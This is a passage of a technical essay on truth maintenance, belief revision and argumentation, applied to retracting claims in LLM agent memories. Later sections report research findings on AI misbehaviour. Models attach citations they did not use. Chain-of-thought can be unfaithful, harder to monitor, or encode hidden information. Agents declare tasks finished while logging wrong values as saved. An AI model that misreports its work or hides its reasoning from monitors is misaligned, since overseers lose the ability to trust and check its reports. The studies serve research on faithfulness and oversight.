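The OUT list lets a program rely on an assumption until it learns otherwise. The drug agent can accept the trial report unless the journal has retracted it:

| Claim | IN list | OUT list |
|---|---|---|
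| A, the trial report is sound | the journal published it | the journal has retracted it |
| B, the registry is sound | none | none |
| c1, first justification | A | none |
| c1, second justification | B | none |
| c2 | A | none |
| c3 | c1, c2 | none |
| c4 | c3, B | none |

When the retraction notice arrives, the system relabels the claims:

1. "The journal has retracted it" becomes in. The only justification for A now fails, so A goes out.
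2. The system follows the arrows forward from A and suspends the label of every claim whose current support runs through it. If c1 currently rests on A, that means all four claims.
3. It looks for a suspended claim with a justification that the settled claims satisfy. Claim c1 has one, because B is in, so c1 goes back in with B as its recorded support.
4. It repeats step 3 until no other claim qualifies. Claim c2 has no second justification, c3 needs c2, and c4 needs c3, so all three go out.

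This requires no language model calls. If the journal later reinstates the report, the same procedure restores c2, c3 and c4 without any new reasoning.

### Why claims that cite each other must both fall

Suppose the agent has also recorded c3 as a second reason for c2, which creates the circle from the discussion of provenance expressions. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes a simpler way to relabel. The system follows the arrows forward from the failed claim and switches each claim to out, but it stops at any claim that has another justification. Taken literally, this rule goes wrong here because it stops at c1 because of B and at c2 because of c3, so all four claims stay in after the trial report is withdrawn.

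Doyle's procedure avoids this by suspending both c2 and c3 before trying to restore either. Neither can be restored first because each depends on the other, so the procedure withdraws both, along with c4.

Their justifications alone do not rule out the other answer, because c2 and c3 each have a satisfied justification if both are in, and neither does if both are out. The justifications establish only that if one claim holds, so does the other. A system that accepted c2 and c3 on this basis would also have to accept any two invented claims about the drug that cite each other as support. A truth maintenance system therefore requires well-founded support, meaning that the reasons for a claim must lead back to the roots without passing through the claim itself. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester states for pairs of claims that if Q appears among the reasons for P, then P must not appear among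 the reasons for Q.

OUT lists can also create a loop that leaves a claim without a stable label. This happens when the claim is on the OUT list of its only justification. While the claim is out, the justification holds and brings it in, which makes the justification fail and puts the claim out again.

### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

Recorded reasons also help when the agent knows that something is wrong but not what. Suppose it finds a new dose study, root D, which it trusts at 0.6. According to D, a higher dose does not lower blood pressure any further, which contradicts c3.

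Dependency-directed backtracking follows the recorded reasons from a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it. Stallman and Sussman published the method in 1977, and Doyle built it into his system. Here the reasons lead from c3 through c1 and c2 to A, and from the opposing finding to D. The system also records that A and D cannot both be true, so that the program does not repeat the mistake. The more obvious remedy, undoing the most recent assumption and then each earlier one until the conflict disappears, can take longer. Shapiro imagines a store of 100 statements in which the 101st reveals a contradiction. If the third statement is at fault, the program has to work back through 97 others first.

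Even small problems can involve many avoidable calculations. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, gives a puzzle with three yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination takes 24 demanding calculations, and undoing the latest choice first takes 14, eight of which are avoidable.

Tracing a contradiction back to its premises can identify one that isn't responsible for it. If the recorded support for c1 is B, tracing also leads to B. Withdrawing B would not help, because A would then support c1 and the contradiction would return.

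### De Kleer's labels

De Kleer's version stores each claim's minimal support sets as its label, so c1 has the label {A}, {B} and c4 has {A, B}. The system computes these sets as in the support-set reading of provenance expressions, but it also deletes any set that contains a known contradiction. De Kleer calls contradictory sets, such as {A, D}, "nogoods".

Retraction is then simple. The agent keeps a list of the roots it currently accepts, called the context, and a claim is in if at least one set in its label lies within that list. Withdrawing A and then B gives:

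| Event | Context | Claims that are in | Support probability of c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B | c1, c2, c3, c4 | 0.98 |
| Agent withdraws A | B | c1 | 0.80 |
| Agent withdraws B too | empty | none | 0 |
| Agent reinstates A | A | c1, c2, c3 | 0.90 |

Only the context changes in this table. The same labels also work for partial doubt. If the journal only expresses concern about the report and the agent lowers A from 0.90 to 0.50, c1 falls to 0.90, c2 and c3 to 0.50, and c4 to 0.40.

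De Kleer, who worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits, wanted a system that could hold contradictory assumptions at the same time. A fault-finding program assumes that every component works, and when its predictions clash, at least one of the assumptions behind the clash must be wrong. Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs, so to compare two diagnoses it has to relabel everything each time it switches. With de Kleer's labels, a contradiction affects only the claims that depend on the contradictory set of assumptions. The drug agent could keep working out what follows if A is right and what follows if D is right.

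The agent can lower its confidence in both A and D instead of rejecting one of them. If A and D are independent before the conflict appears, the probability that they do not both hold is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. Given that they do not both hold, A holds with probability 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78 and D with probability 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13. The support for c2 falls from 0.90 to 0.78, and the agent loses much of its confidence in the new study.

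The drawback of de Kleer's system is the size of its labels. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 findings, and each finding has two alternative sources. The derivation graph has only 40 roots and 41 steps, so Doyle's procedure can relabel it quickly. But each way of choosing one source per finding is a separate minimal support set, so the conclusion's label contains 2^20 sets, more than a million. McAllester points out that de Kleer's system can need exponential time and space to answer a query that ordinary relabelling answers in linear time. De Kleer's system is worth using when labels stay small and the program switches contexts often.

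Labels also omit the intermediate steps. The label {A, B} doesn't show how the agent got from the trial report to c4, so an agent that has to explain its reasoning also needs the justifications. One sensible design is to store justifications for every claim and compute labels only for the claims that matter.

### Keeping reasons or changing as little as possible

Neither system determines whether to blame A or D. Some guidance comes from a separate tradition in logic, which began with a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Their theory, called AGM after their initials, sets conditions for three operations. As *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) summarizes them, expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. Two principles guide all three: lose as little information as possible,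 and give up the least important, or least "entrenched", beliefs first.

AGM represents beliefs as a set that contains all its logical consequences, and it does not record which beliefs were derived from which. It formalizes the coherence view that Pollock and Gillies reject. Truth maintenance is based on the foundations view, which makes every derived belief depend on its reasons.

The two can give different results for the same retraction. Suppose the agent must give up A. Its closed set of beliefs contains c2 and "if c2, then A", which follows from A. Together they imply A, so the agent must drop one of them, and minimal change alone doesn't determine which. If the agent ranks c2 higher, it will still believe that the effect grows with dose after losing its only evidence for that claim. In Doyle's system, c2 goes out whatever its rank.

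Conclusions often hold after one of their premises fails, and a defender of minimal change can cite this against the foundations view. For example, when Xu and colleagues recomputed meta-analyses without retracted trials, most still showed an effect in the same direction. But most of those results were also supported by other trials, so a system that records alternative justifications would have kept them. The foundations view discards supported conclusions mainly when the record of their justifications is incomplete.

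Minimal change is more useful for choosing among roots. Shapiro suggests rejecting the root whose removal takes the fewest other claims with it, though in 1998 he knew of no system that did so. Used alone, this would be a bad rule for an agent with a long memory. Removing A would also remove c2, c3 and c4, while removing D would remove almost nothing else, so the agent would keep A even if D were the better study. An early mistake would become harder to remove as the agent built more on it. Ranking roots by trustworthiness avoids this, but someone has to supply the ranking, and Almeida and Casals note that AGM gives limited guidance on where to get it. They add that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case.

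A compromise is to apply minimal change only to a finite "base" of beliefs that the agent adopted directly, and then rederive everything else. For the drug agent, the base would be its roots. Almeida and Casals consider the theory of belief bases mature enough to build into real agents.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theoretical computer scientists had to withdraw one of their own premises in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of clauses with three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) of 1999 was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Researchers could not prove such bounds, so for many problems they proved conditional ones of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard".

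Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes how OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where m is the number of clauses. The second exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every c. A stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, implies ETH and falls with it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, so ETH would stay withdrawn even if one of the two proofs failed.

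A derivation graph sorts the consequences into four groups:

| Claim | Rested on | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| If ETH is true, no algorithm finds k mutually linked points among n in time f(k) × n^o(k) | a proof | still in |
| No algorithm finds them in that time | the same proof and ETH | out, unless it has other support |
| 3-SAT needs exponential time | ETH | false |
| The best known algorithm for the Travelling Salesman problem takes roughly 2^n | published algorithms | still in |

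The conditional theorem survives because its proof never assumed that ETH is true. Doyle's system handles this case with a conditional-proof justification, which supports a claim of the form "B follows from A" whether or not the program believes A. In de Kleer's terms, the theorem's label contains the empty set, whereas the second claim's label was {ETH}. Fortnow makes the same point about the second claim, that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false.

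Some hardness claims did become false, because they implied the premise as well as following from it. The 3SUM problem asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and a separate conjecture held that no algorithm solves it substantially faster than n². Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that Anthropic found one that takes time O(n^1.9992). Researchers had shown that 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so either all of them have a faster algorithm or none does. The claims that these problems need quadratic time are therefore false. An agent that records only that the conjecture implies those claims would label them unsupported rather than false.

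The Travelling Salesman problem shows the danger of withdrawing claims by topic. Textbooks discuss it alongside 3-SAT, but translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm doesn't help. A search for notes similar to "ETH is false" would probably still return notes about the problem.

A failed premise can also be replaced with a weaker one. Gasarch suggests assuming that 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(n^c) for some c between 0 and 1. The old conclusions do not carry over automatically, and each has to be derived again from the weaker premise. Practical beliefs need different treatment. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The belief that large 3-SAT problems can be hard in practice therefore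 keeps the support it already had from experience with real programs.

This sorting is impossible if the record omits the conditions that conclusions depend on. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) discusses the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's complaint about press reports, including the claim that nobody could improve on the standard method for edit distance, a measure of how much two texts differ. That result depended on SETH. An agent that stored the claim without this condition would have no record connecting it to SETH, much as a memory product that drops "probably" keeps no record that a claim was uncertain. Fortnow thought in 2016 that a refutation of SETH was unlikely in the near future, but even well-informed trust in a root premise is no reason to leave it out of the record.

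### Retraction in agent memories

In the cases above, someone announces that the premise has failed. Agents more often meet new facts that undermine an old note without mentioning it. If a traveller changes destination, a saved train recommendation becomes useless, even though nobody cancels it. The benchmark STALE (Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such changes. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the memory system LightMem failed to adapt its behaviour in 78.6% of the STALE cases in which it had already retrieved the updated evidence. This suggests that retrieving the new fact is not enough, and that the agent must also connect it to the old note.

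*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that applies truth maintenance to notes in ordinary language. A model decides which notes the new evidence replaces, and software then follows dependency links from those notes to the ones that relied on them. The system uses four labels: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. It never deletes a note, because a replaced fact is still the right answer to a question about the past.

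On a test of 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Removing propagation raised errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions that contained them. A simpler system that rewrote notes in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly.

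Propagation could make little difference in this test because the model could usually work out the consequences itself. Each case had six old notes, and the model saw up to five items at once, nearly always including the new evidence. Propagation should matter most when the model cannot see the link between a premise and a conclusion. The agent could not see that link in the earlier experiment with signing keys, and recording dependencies prevented nearly all the wrong publications.

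The PACMI test is also limited because annotators supplied the dependency arrows, which an agent would have to record for itself, and because every case had the same chain of three notes, without alternative support. PACMI's rule passes doubt along every arrow and keeps the most severe label that reaches a note. In the drug example, losing A would therefore mark c1 as needing verification even though B still supports it. This errs on the side of caution, but in a large store it could send many sound notes back for checking.

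*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks claims in a conversation instead of a store of notes. A model translates each remark into operations such as "observe", "support" or "revise", and software records what each claim depends on. A new statement counts as grounded only if everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, still stands. In 64 scenarios with correct dependencies, following the whole chain found exactly the affected claims every time, while following it for only one step did so in 13.

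GPT-4o, now an old model, also got all 64 right when it saw just the relevant chain, and 61 when it had to find the chain in 51,000 tokens. The main advantage of the map is therefore speed, since a query takes less than a microsecond after 2,000 turns. The clearest accuracy result comes from long conversations on open topics, where tracking support helped only when a premise had later changed. In those cases, the system scored 0.249, compared with 0.202 for ordinary retrieval. When every premise still held, the scores were 0.347 and 0.353.

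This map has no "or" either, so it needs two records to represent the two routes to c1, one for c1 from A and one for c1 from B. A claim built on c1 then needs a record for each version, or it will be withdrawn whenever the version it cites is withdrawn. With 20 findings from two sources each, the records would multiply just as de Kleer's labels do.

Xiong and colleagues' system, TRACE, is designed for an agent that rejoins a team after the others have changed the plan. It first drops any saved note that a recorded link marks as replaced or revoked. For changes without such a link, a model scans what happened in the agent's absence for events that might undermine a note, and a second check decides whether each one does. On the part of STALE where changes are only implied, TRACE was 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points more accurate than the best comparison method, depending on the model. It brought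 no consistent gain on a test where updates explicitly replaced old facts, because ordinary storage handles those updates.

In a smaller comparison with one Qwen model, TRACE scored 59%. A system that instead reworks its whole memory whenever something changes scored 81% but used four times as many tokens. Both use a model to rediscover links that the agent could have recorded when it wrote the note.

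### What retraction cannot undo

The agent may have acted on the trial report before the report fails. Suppose it has emailed a clinic to recommend a higher dose because of c4. Labelling c4 "out" does not recall the email, and "I sent the recommendation" is still true because it rests on the mail log, not on the trial. The agent should keep that record and add a task to send a correction. To find such cases, the graph needs arrows from claims to the actions they led to, like the "used by" arrows in PACMI.

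Cleaning up an agent's history without correcting the error it saved can do harm. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents mid-task at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value. They edited the history but left the wrong value in place, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured the share of the next few values that ended up correct.

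| History the next model saw | Correct values |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50% |
| Original plus an empty note | 51% |
| Original plus a note naming the mistake and the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two versions contain the same correct value, but the rewritten history also implies that the work is done. The models did worse with the rewritten history than with the uncorrected mistake. The two edits differ in other ways too, such as who seems to have written them, so the false account may not explain the whole gap.

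In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues either kept or secretly reversed an agent's change to a database, then told the next model that the write had succeeded or failed. When the change had been reversed, a report of success cut the completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change had been kept, the same report raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

This complicates the finding by Sinha and colleagues that a history full of mistakes leads a model to make more of them. Deleting the mistakes may remove that influence, but it also hides unfinished work. A short correction beside the original entry is better while the effects of a mistake persist. These effects often go unnoticed. Of 1,074 runs in the first experiment's source data that an agent declared finished, 393 left a wrong value that the agent's log recorded as successfully saved.

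## Whether the recorded reasons are the ones the model relied on

Truth maintenance withdraws the right claims only if the recorded justifications are correct. Doyle and de Kleer designed their systems for programs that applied explicit rules, so the program could record the premises of each step directly. A language model writes its reasons as more text, which may name a source the model did not use, omit one it did, or present two documents as alternatives when the conclusion needed both.

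### An audit of support labels

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Vishisht Choudhary had Claude Sonnet build a knowledge graph, a store of things and the relations between them, from 300 abstracts of cancer papers. Journals had retracted 61 of these papers. The finished graph had 24,381 items of four kinds:

- 2,784 claims taken directly from the abstracts
- 165 merges, each a decision that several names refer to the same thing
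- 21,373 relations that follow from the claims and merges by fixed rules
- 59 summaries of groups of related things

The model wrote each merge or summary and its support label in the same call. The labels work like de Kleer's, listing alternative support sets, so software could apply a retraction to the whole graph in at most 21 milliseconds without calling the model.

To check the labels, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence, showed the model what was left, and asked it five times whether it would still reach the item. Four or five positive answers meant the item should stay, none or one meant it should go, and items with two or three were not counted. The audit covered every merge and summary affected by withdrawing either the 61 retracted papers or all statements that used a relation judged unsound.

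| Labels that agreed with the audit | Retracted papers withdrawn | Unsound relation withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 68% (13 of 19) | 85% (22 of 26) |
| Summaries, original labels | 33% (2 of 6) | 36% (8 of 22) |
| Summaries, sets that must support the whole text | 100% (7 of 7) | 90% (19 of 21) |
| Single sentences of summaries | 100% (61 of 61) | 88% (106 of 121) |

Some of these groups are tiny, so Choudhary added ten random retractions. The original labels wrongly kept 41% of 109 summaries and 18% of 238 merges. Merge labels also did better than summary labels in a graph of US Supreme Court opinions and in one built by Claude Opus 5.5. But the size of the problem varied a lot. After the real retractions, Opus's labels wrongly kept 8% of the affected summaries and Sonnet's kept 67%.

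### Why the shape of a label matters

In the first audit, every wrong label on a summary kept text that should have been removed. These errors came mostly from the label format. Suppose the drug agent writes a two-sentence summary: "The effect grows with dose. Patients in ordinary care also improve." The first sentence rests on trial report A and the second on registry B. When asked what each sentence rests on, the model correctly answers {A} and {B}. But the software stores these as alternatives for the whole summary, so the label means A + B when the summary needs both sources, A · B. If the journal then retracts the trial report, the software keeps both sentences because {B} still counts as support for the whole summary.

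Asking for sets that each support the entire summary removed this error, but the new labels led the software to delete nearly every affected summary, including any part that still had support. With one label per sentence, Choudhary could delete only the sentences that had lost their support and keep part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. This format also led the model to write 857 sentences averaging 7 words, instead of 181 averaging 16, so part of the improvement came from making simpler claims.

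Even the flawed labels were useful in searches. Deleting only the claims taken directly from retracted papers, as existing tools do, lowered the share of test searches that returned an invalid item from 32.2% to 28.0%. Following the labels lowered it to 0.8%, and removing every affected summary regardless of its label lowered it to 0.4%. Deleting everything with any recorded link to a withdrawn statement lowered it to zero and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the valid results, so knowing about alternative support saved only a little on this test.

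### Why building the graph again does not settle it

An agent could do without labels by rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers and comparing the two versions, but builds can differ even when the input is the same. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, whereas leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed 6,248. The second number is presumably smaller because that build reused stored answers wherever the prompt had not changed.

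The larger number somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Most of the differences it counts are in relations derived by rule, where one different claim can change many relations, and a reworded summary counts as a new item. Still, the two builds shared no summaries, so nobody could have determined the effect of a retraction by comparing them. Rebuilding would work for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

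### What the model would repeat and what the sources support

The audit measures whether the model would still produce an item, which it may do even when the remaining sources don't support that item. Suppose the journal retracts the trial report and someone asks the agent whether it would still conclude that the drug's effect grows with dose. The agent might answer yes five times out of five because its training data covered similar drugs or included the retracted trial. The audit would then keep c2 even though no remaining source mentions dose. The claim could still be true, but its support probability would be zero.

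Choudhary tried to reduce this problem by hiding the model's earlier conclusion from it. But the share of merges that the labels dropped and the model would still make rose instead, from 11% to 26% after the retractions and from 4% to 22% after the other withdrawal. The model apparently judged by how similar the names looked and by what it already knew. Using Opus as a second judge changed few verdicts, but Opus could also have relied on its own training data. Measuring support directly would require people to read the surviving sources, which nobody has done for this graph.

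The right standard depends on the task. Someone who wants the graph this model would have built without the retracted papers can use the audit as it is. An agent that has to defend a dose recommendation to a clinic needs support from the sources.

### Missing and invented arrows

Individual arrows in a derivation graph can also be wrong. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that records which evidence each claim needs and which claims each statement in a manuscript relies on. When someone rejects a piece of evidence, the ledger blocks the statements that no longer have support. The researchers generated artificial projects with known dependencies, damaged the record in various ways, rejected some evidence, and counted the invalid statements the ledger still allowed.

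| Damage to the record | Invalid statements still in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of true arrows missing | 17.2% |
| 10% missing | 24.2% |
| 20% missing | 42.2% |
| All joint requirements recorded as separate supports | 57.1% |
| 10% false supporting arrows added | 23.4% |
| 30% false supporting arrows added | 61.2% |

A few missing arrows do so much damage because a claim often needs several premises, and a withdrawal often has to pass through several steps. Suppose one of the drug graph's seven arrows, the one from the trial report to c2, is missing, so the agent treats c2 as a root. When the journal retracts the report, c1 survives through the registry, as it should. But c2, c3 and c4 also stay, when all three should be withdrawn. If a withdrawal has to pass through four arrows and each has a 95% chance of being in the record, it gets through only 81% of the time.

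False arrows do harm by creating alternative support. If the agent wrongly records that the registry alone also establishes c2, the expression for c2 changes from A to A + B. Then c2, c3 and c4 stay in the store after the trial report fails, because the registry still appears to support c2. A test of completeness alone would give this record a perfect score, since no true arrow is missing.

In the experiment with signing keys, recording a false dependency was much less dangerous than missing a real one. Wang and colleagues treated every recorded dependency as a requirement, so an extra one could only cause an unnecessary check. When they deleted 5%, 10% and 20% of the dependencies, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the objects affected by a failure further up the chain. An agent that is unsure whether a source is an alternative or a requirement should therefore record it as a requirement.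 It may recheck some sound claims, but it will not keep an unsound claim because of a source that never supported it.

Kumar and colleagues' percentages come from synthetic data and depend on the mix of claims they chose, in which 30% rested on a single piece of evidence, 25% on several pieces jointly and 20% on alternative groups. They treat only the direction and mechanism of the effects as informative. They did not measure how many arrows a real research agent omits or invents, which an operator would need to know before using these results to estimate a risk.

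### Citations and explanations that came after the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model relied on the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a citation can be correct without being faithful, when a model answers from memory and then adds a plausible citation that it did not use to produce the answer.

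Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether models rely on the passages they cite. They copied four words of a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, a model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still provided. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

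Wallat and colleagues put the share of unfaithful citations at up to 57%, but they did not control for citations the model would have made anyway. Khan and Bhuyan's test shows why that control matters. In one version, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of those passages before the change, so the high rates alone don't show that its citations were unfaithful. They also tested three models that had been further trained with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the model they started from. All four models were small, with 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to current systems.

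*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three related ways that written reasoning can mislead, and no single test detects all of them. The model may settle on an answer first and then produce a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words do not reflect that computation. Or its choice of words may encode information that a reader cannot see.

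The leading companies report mixed trends. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and less faithful in some scenarios. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves nothing to record. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models.

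A model's explanations contain information about what drives its answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed five predictor models another model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to predict its answer for a slightly different patient. Adding the model's explanation removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which of 18 models had written it. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not take active measures, then chose to act when the genders of the people at risk were swapped.

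### Recording reasons at once or finding them later

Wang and colleagues traced the effect of timing in the signing-key experiment to dependencies missing from the record. The model recorded every dependency when the user stated it in the same conversation as the verdict, 84% when the user had stated it in an earlier conversation, and 66% when it came up later, and it invented none. The agent published 1 of 370 objects it should have held back when the record of the chain was complete, and 40 of 81 when a dependency was missing.

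Recording reasons early also costs little. Support labels made up about a quarter of the text that models wrote to build the cancer graph, and would have cost about $0.30 at list prices.

Reading a model's reasoning afterwards is a poor way to find which steps affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen models 50 times from each point in their solutions to maths problems and measured how often they reached the original answer. In one solution, a remark about rechecking the set-up made no difference to this rate, but a very similar remark about one point's coordinates exposed a sign error and raised it from 52% to 94%. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps made a clear difference. Models that read the finished text could hardly pick out such steps in correct solutions, even after training for the task.

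Their measure cannot replace a derivation graph, however, because a step can be logically required and still score zero when a capable model would have reached the same result from any point in the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls stated reasoning necessary if changing it changes the answer, but a proof can be valid without meeting that condition.

For retraction, what supports a claim matters more than how the model reached it. If the agent guessed c2 from memory and later found that the trial report establishes it, A is a good reason to record. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that adding citations to a finished draft can work better than citing while writing. On one set of questions, the best method that added citations afterward included 75% of the right sources, compared with 37% for the best method that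 cited while writing. On a fact-checking test, citing while writing was more accurate but covered far fewer sources. These scores measure whether the sources support the text, so they cannot show which sources the model used.

Even when a model records its reasons at the right time, checking only the sources it cited can miss later changes that could not have been predicted. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that store facts inferred from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts defined by the number of recent meetings. Checking only the cited records for changes missed 16.9% of the changed items after ordinary updates and 32.4% after the person changed a definition. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant later, such as a meeting that puts a new person on the list, or records that became too old to count.

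Watching every record in the calendar or mailbox caught almost all the changes but also marked more than 99% of the unchanged items for rechecking. For the drug agent, a claim such as "A is the largest trial of this drug" has the same weakness, because a new trial can make it false without affecting A. The agent should store the search behind such a claim along with the report and rerun it before relying on the claim.

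## Weighing objections and counter-evidence

Even an accurate derivation graph lists only the reasons in favour of a claim. Suppose the drug agent adds the dose study as root D. The study found no further benefit from a higher dose, and the agent trusts it at 0.6. The graph then gives c3, "a higher dose would lower it further", a support probability of 0.90 and its negation 0.60. Both numbers are correct as measures of support, but the agent can't both recommend a higher dose and advise against it. De Kleer's labels can record that A and D conflict, and Doyle's OUT lists can include an exception that someone foresaw. Argumentation theory is a more general account of how reasons for and against a claim interact.

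### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

An inference is defeasible if new information can overturn its conclusion without casting doubt on its premises. Such information is called a defeater, and Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

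Study D rebuts c3. An audit of the trial would provide an undercutting defeater if it found that the patients on the high dose also took a diuretic, another drug that lowers blood pressure. The trial report's readings would still be accurate, and the trial drug's effect might well grow with dose, but the readings would no longer show that it does.

An undercutter removes less support than a retraction. The report still supports c1, "the drug lowers blood pressure", if its comparison of the standard dose with a placebo was sound. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the audit being correct, independently of the two roots, the support probability of c2 and c3 falls from 0.90 to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and that of c4 falls from 0.72 to 0.22, while c1 stays at 0.98. If the journal had retracted the report, c1 would have dropped to 0.80.

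He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, make the same separation in LARA, a language in which research agents write claims, evidence and objections for a program to check. In one example, two methods score 0.74 and 0.71 on a benchmark. If the improvement vanishes on slightly different data, 0.74 is still larger than 0.71, but the comparison no longer justifies the claim that one method is better.

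### Computing which arguments survive

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, ignoring their content. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. For any set S, let F(S) be all the arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. With finitely many arguments, a program can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing.

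Take three arguments about the trial:

- X: patients on higher doses had lower readings, so the effect grows with dose.
- Y: the high-dose patients also took a diuretic, so their readings do not show the effect of dose.
- Z: pharmacy records show that these patients never received the diuretic, so the audit was wrong.

Y attacks X, and Z attacks Y. The calculation takes three rounds:

1. F(∅) = {Z}, because only Z has no attackers.
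2. F({Z}) = {X, Z}, because Z attacks Y, the only attacker of X.
3. F({X, Z}) = {X, Z}, so the calculation stops.

The grounded extension is {X, Z}. Without Z it would be {Y}, so the pharmacy records restore X, which the audit had defeated, even though they contain no evidence about dose.

When two arguments attack only each other, F(∅) is empty and the grounded extension accepts neither. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and therefore presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican and therefore presumably not. The arguments from the trial report and from study D are in the same position if the agent has no reason to prefer one. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no conflict and defend all their members. Each argument here forms its own preferred extension, so the agent can explore both sides, as it can with de Kleer's labels.

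LARA uses the grounded extension to give each claim one of four statuses:

| Status | Condition | Drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | A complete argument for the claim survives | c2, once the pharmacy records answer the audit |
| Defeated | Complete arguments exist, but all of them are defeated | c2, while the audit stands |
| Contested | No argument for it is accepted, and some are undecided | c3, with the trial and study D in deadlock |
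| Gap | No complete argument exists | c2, after the journal retracts the trial report |

A simple "out" label would cover the last three statuses, but it would hide whether the next step is to answer an objection, break a tie or find evidence.

### Building arguments from premises and rules

Dung's theory takes the arguments and attacks as given. ASPIC+, the subject of Modgil and Prakken's tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, constructs them using premises and rules that the user supplies. Some premises are axioms, which nobody can attack, and the rest are ordinary premises. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules only create a presumption. A premise is already an argument, and applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments makes a longer one. In the drug example, premise A and the defeasible rule "if A, then presumably c2" form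 an argument for c2, which becomes part of the argument for c3.

There are three ways to attack an argument:

- Undermining attacks an ordinary premise, as evidence of faked data would attack A.
- Rebutting attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule, as D attacks c3.
- Undercutting attacks the use of a defeasible rule, as the audit attacks the step from A to c2.

In ASPIC+, an undermining or rebutting attack fails if the part of the argument it targets is stronger than the attacker. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of relative strength, which is awkward for an agent with doubtful sources. An audit that the agent trusts at only 0.05 should lower the support for c2 from 0.90 to about 0.86, but it instead defeats the argument for c2 outright unless another argument attacks the audit.

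The user also has to choose how to compare arguments. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules each argument used. The weakest-link principle compares the weakest premises and the weakest rules, and it prefers an argument only if it is ahead on both. Modgil and Prakken show that the two can disagree with an example about a university library:

- Someone snores, so he is misbehaving, so the library may deny him access.
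- He is a professor, so the library may not deny him access.

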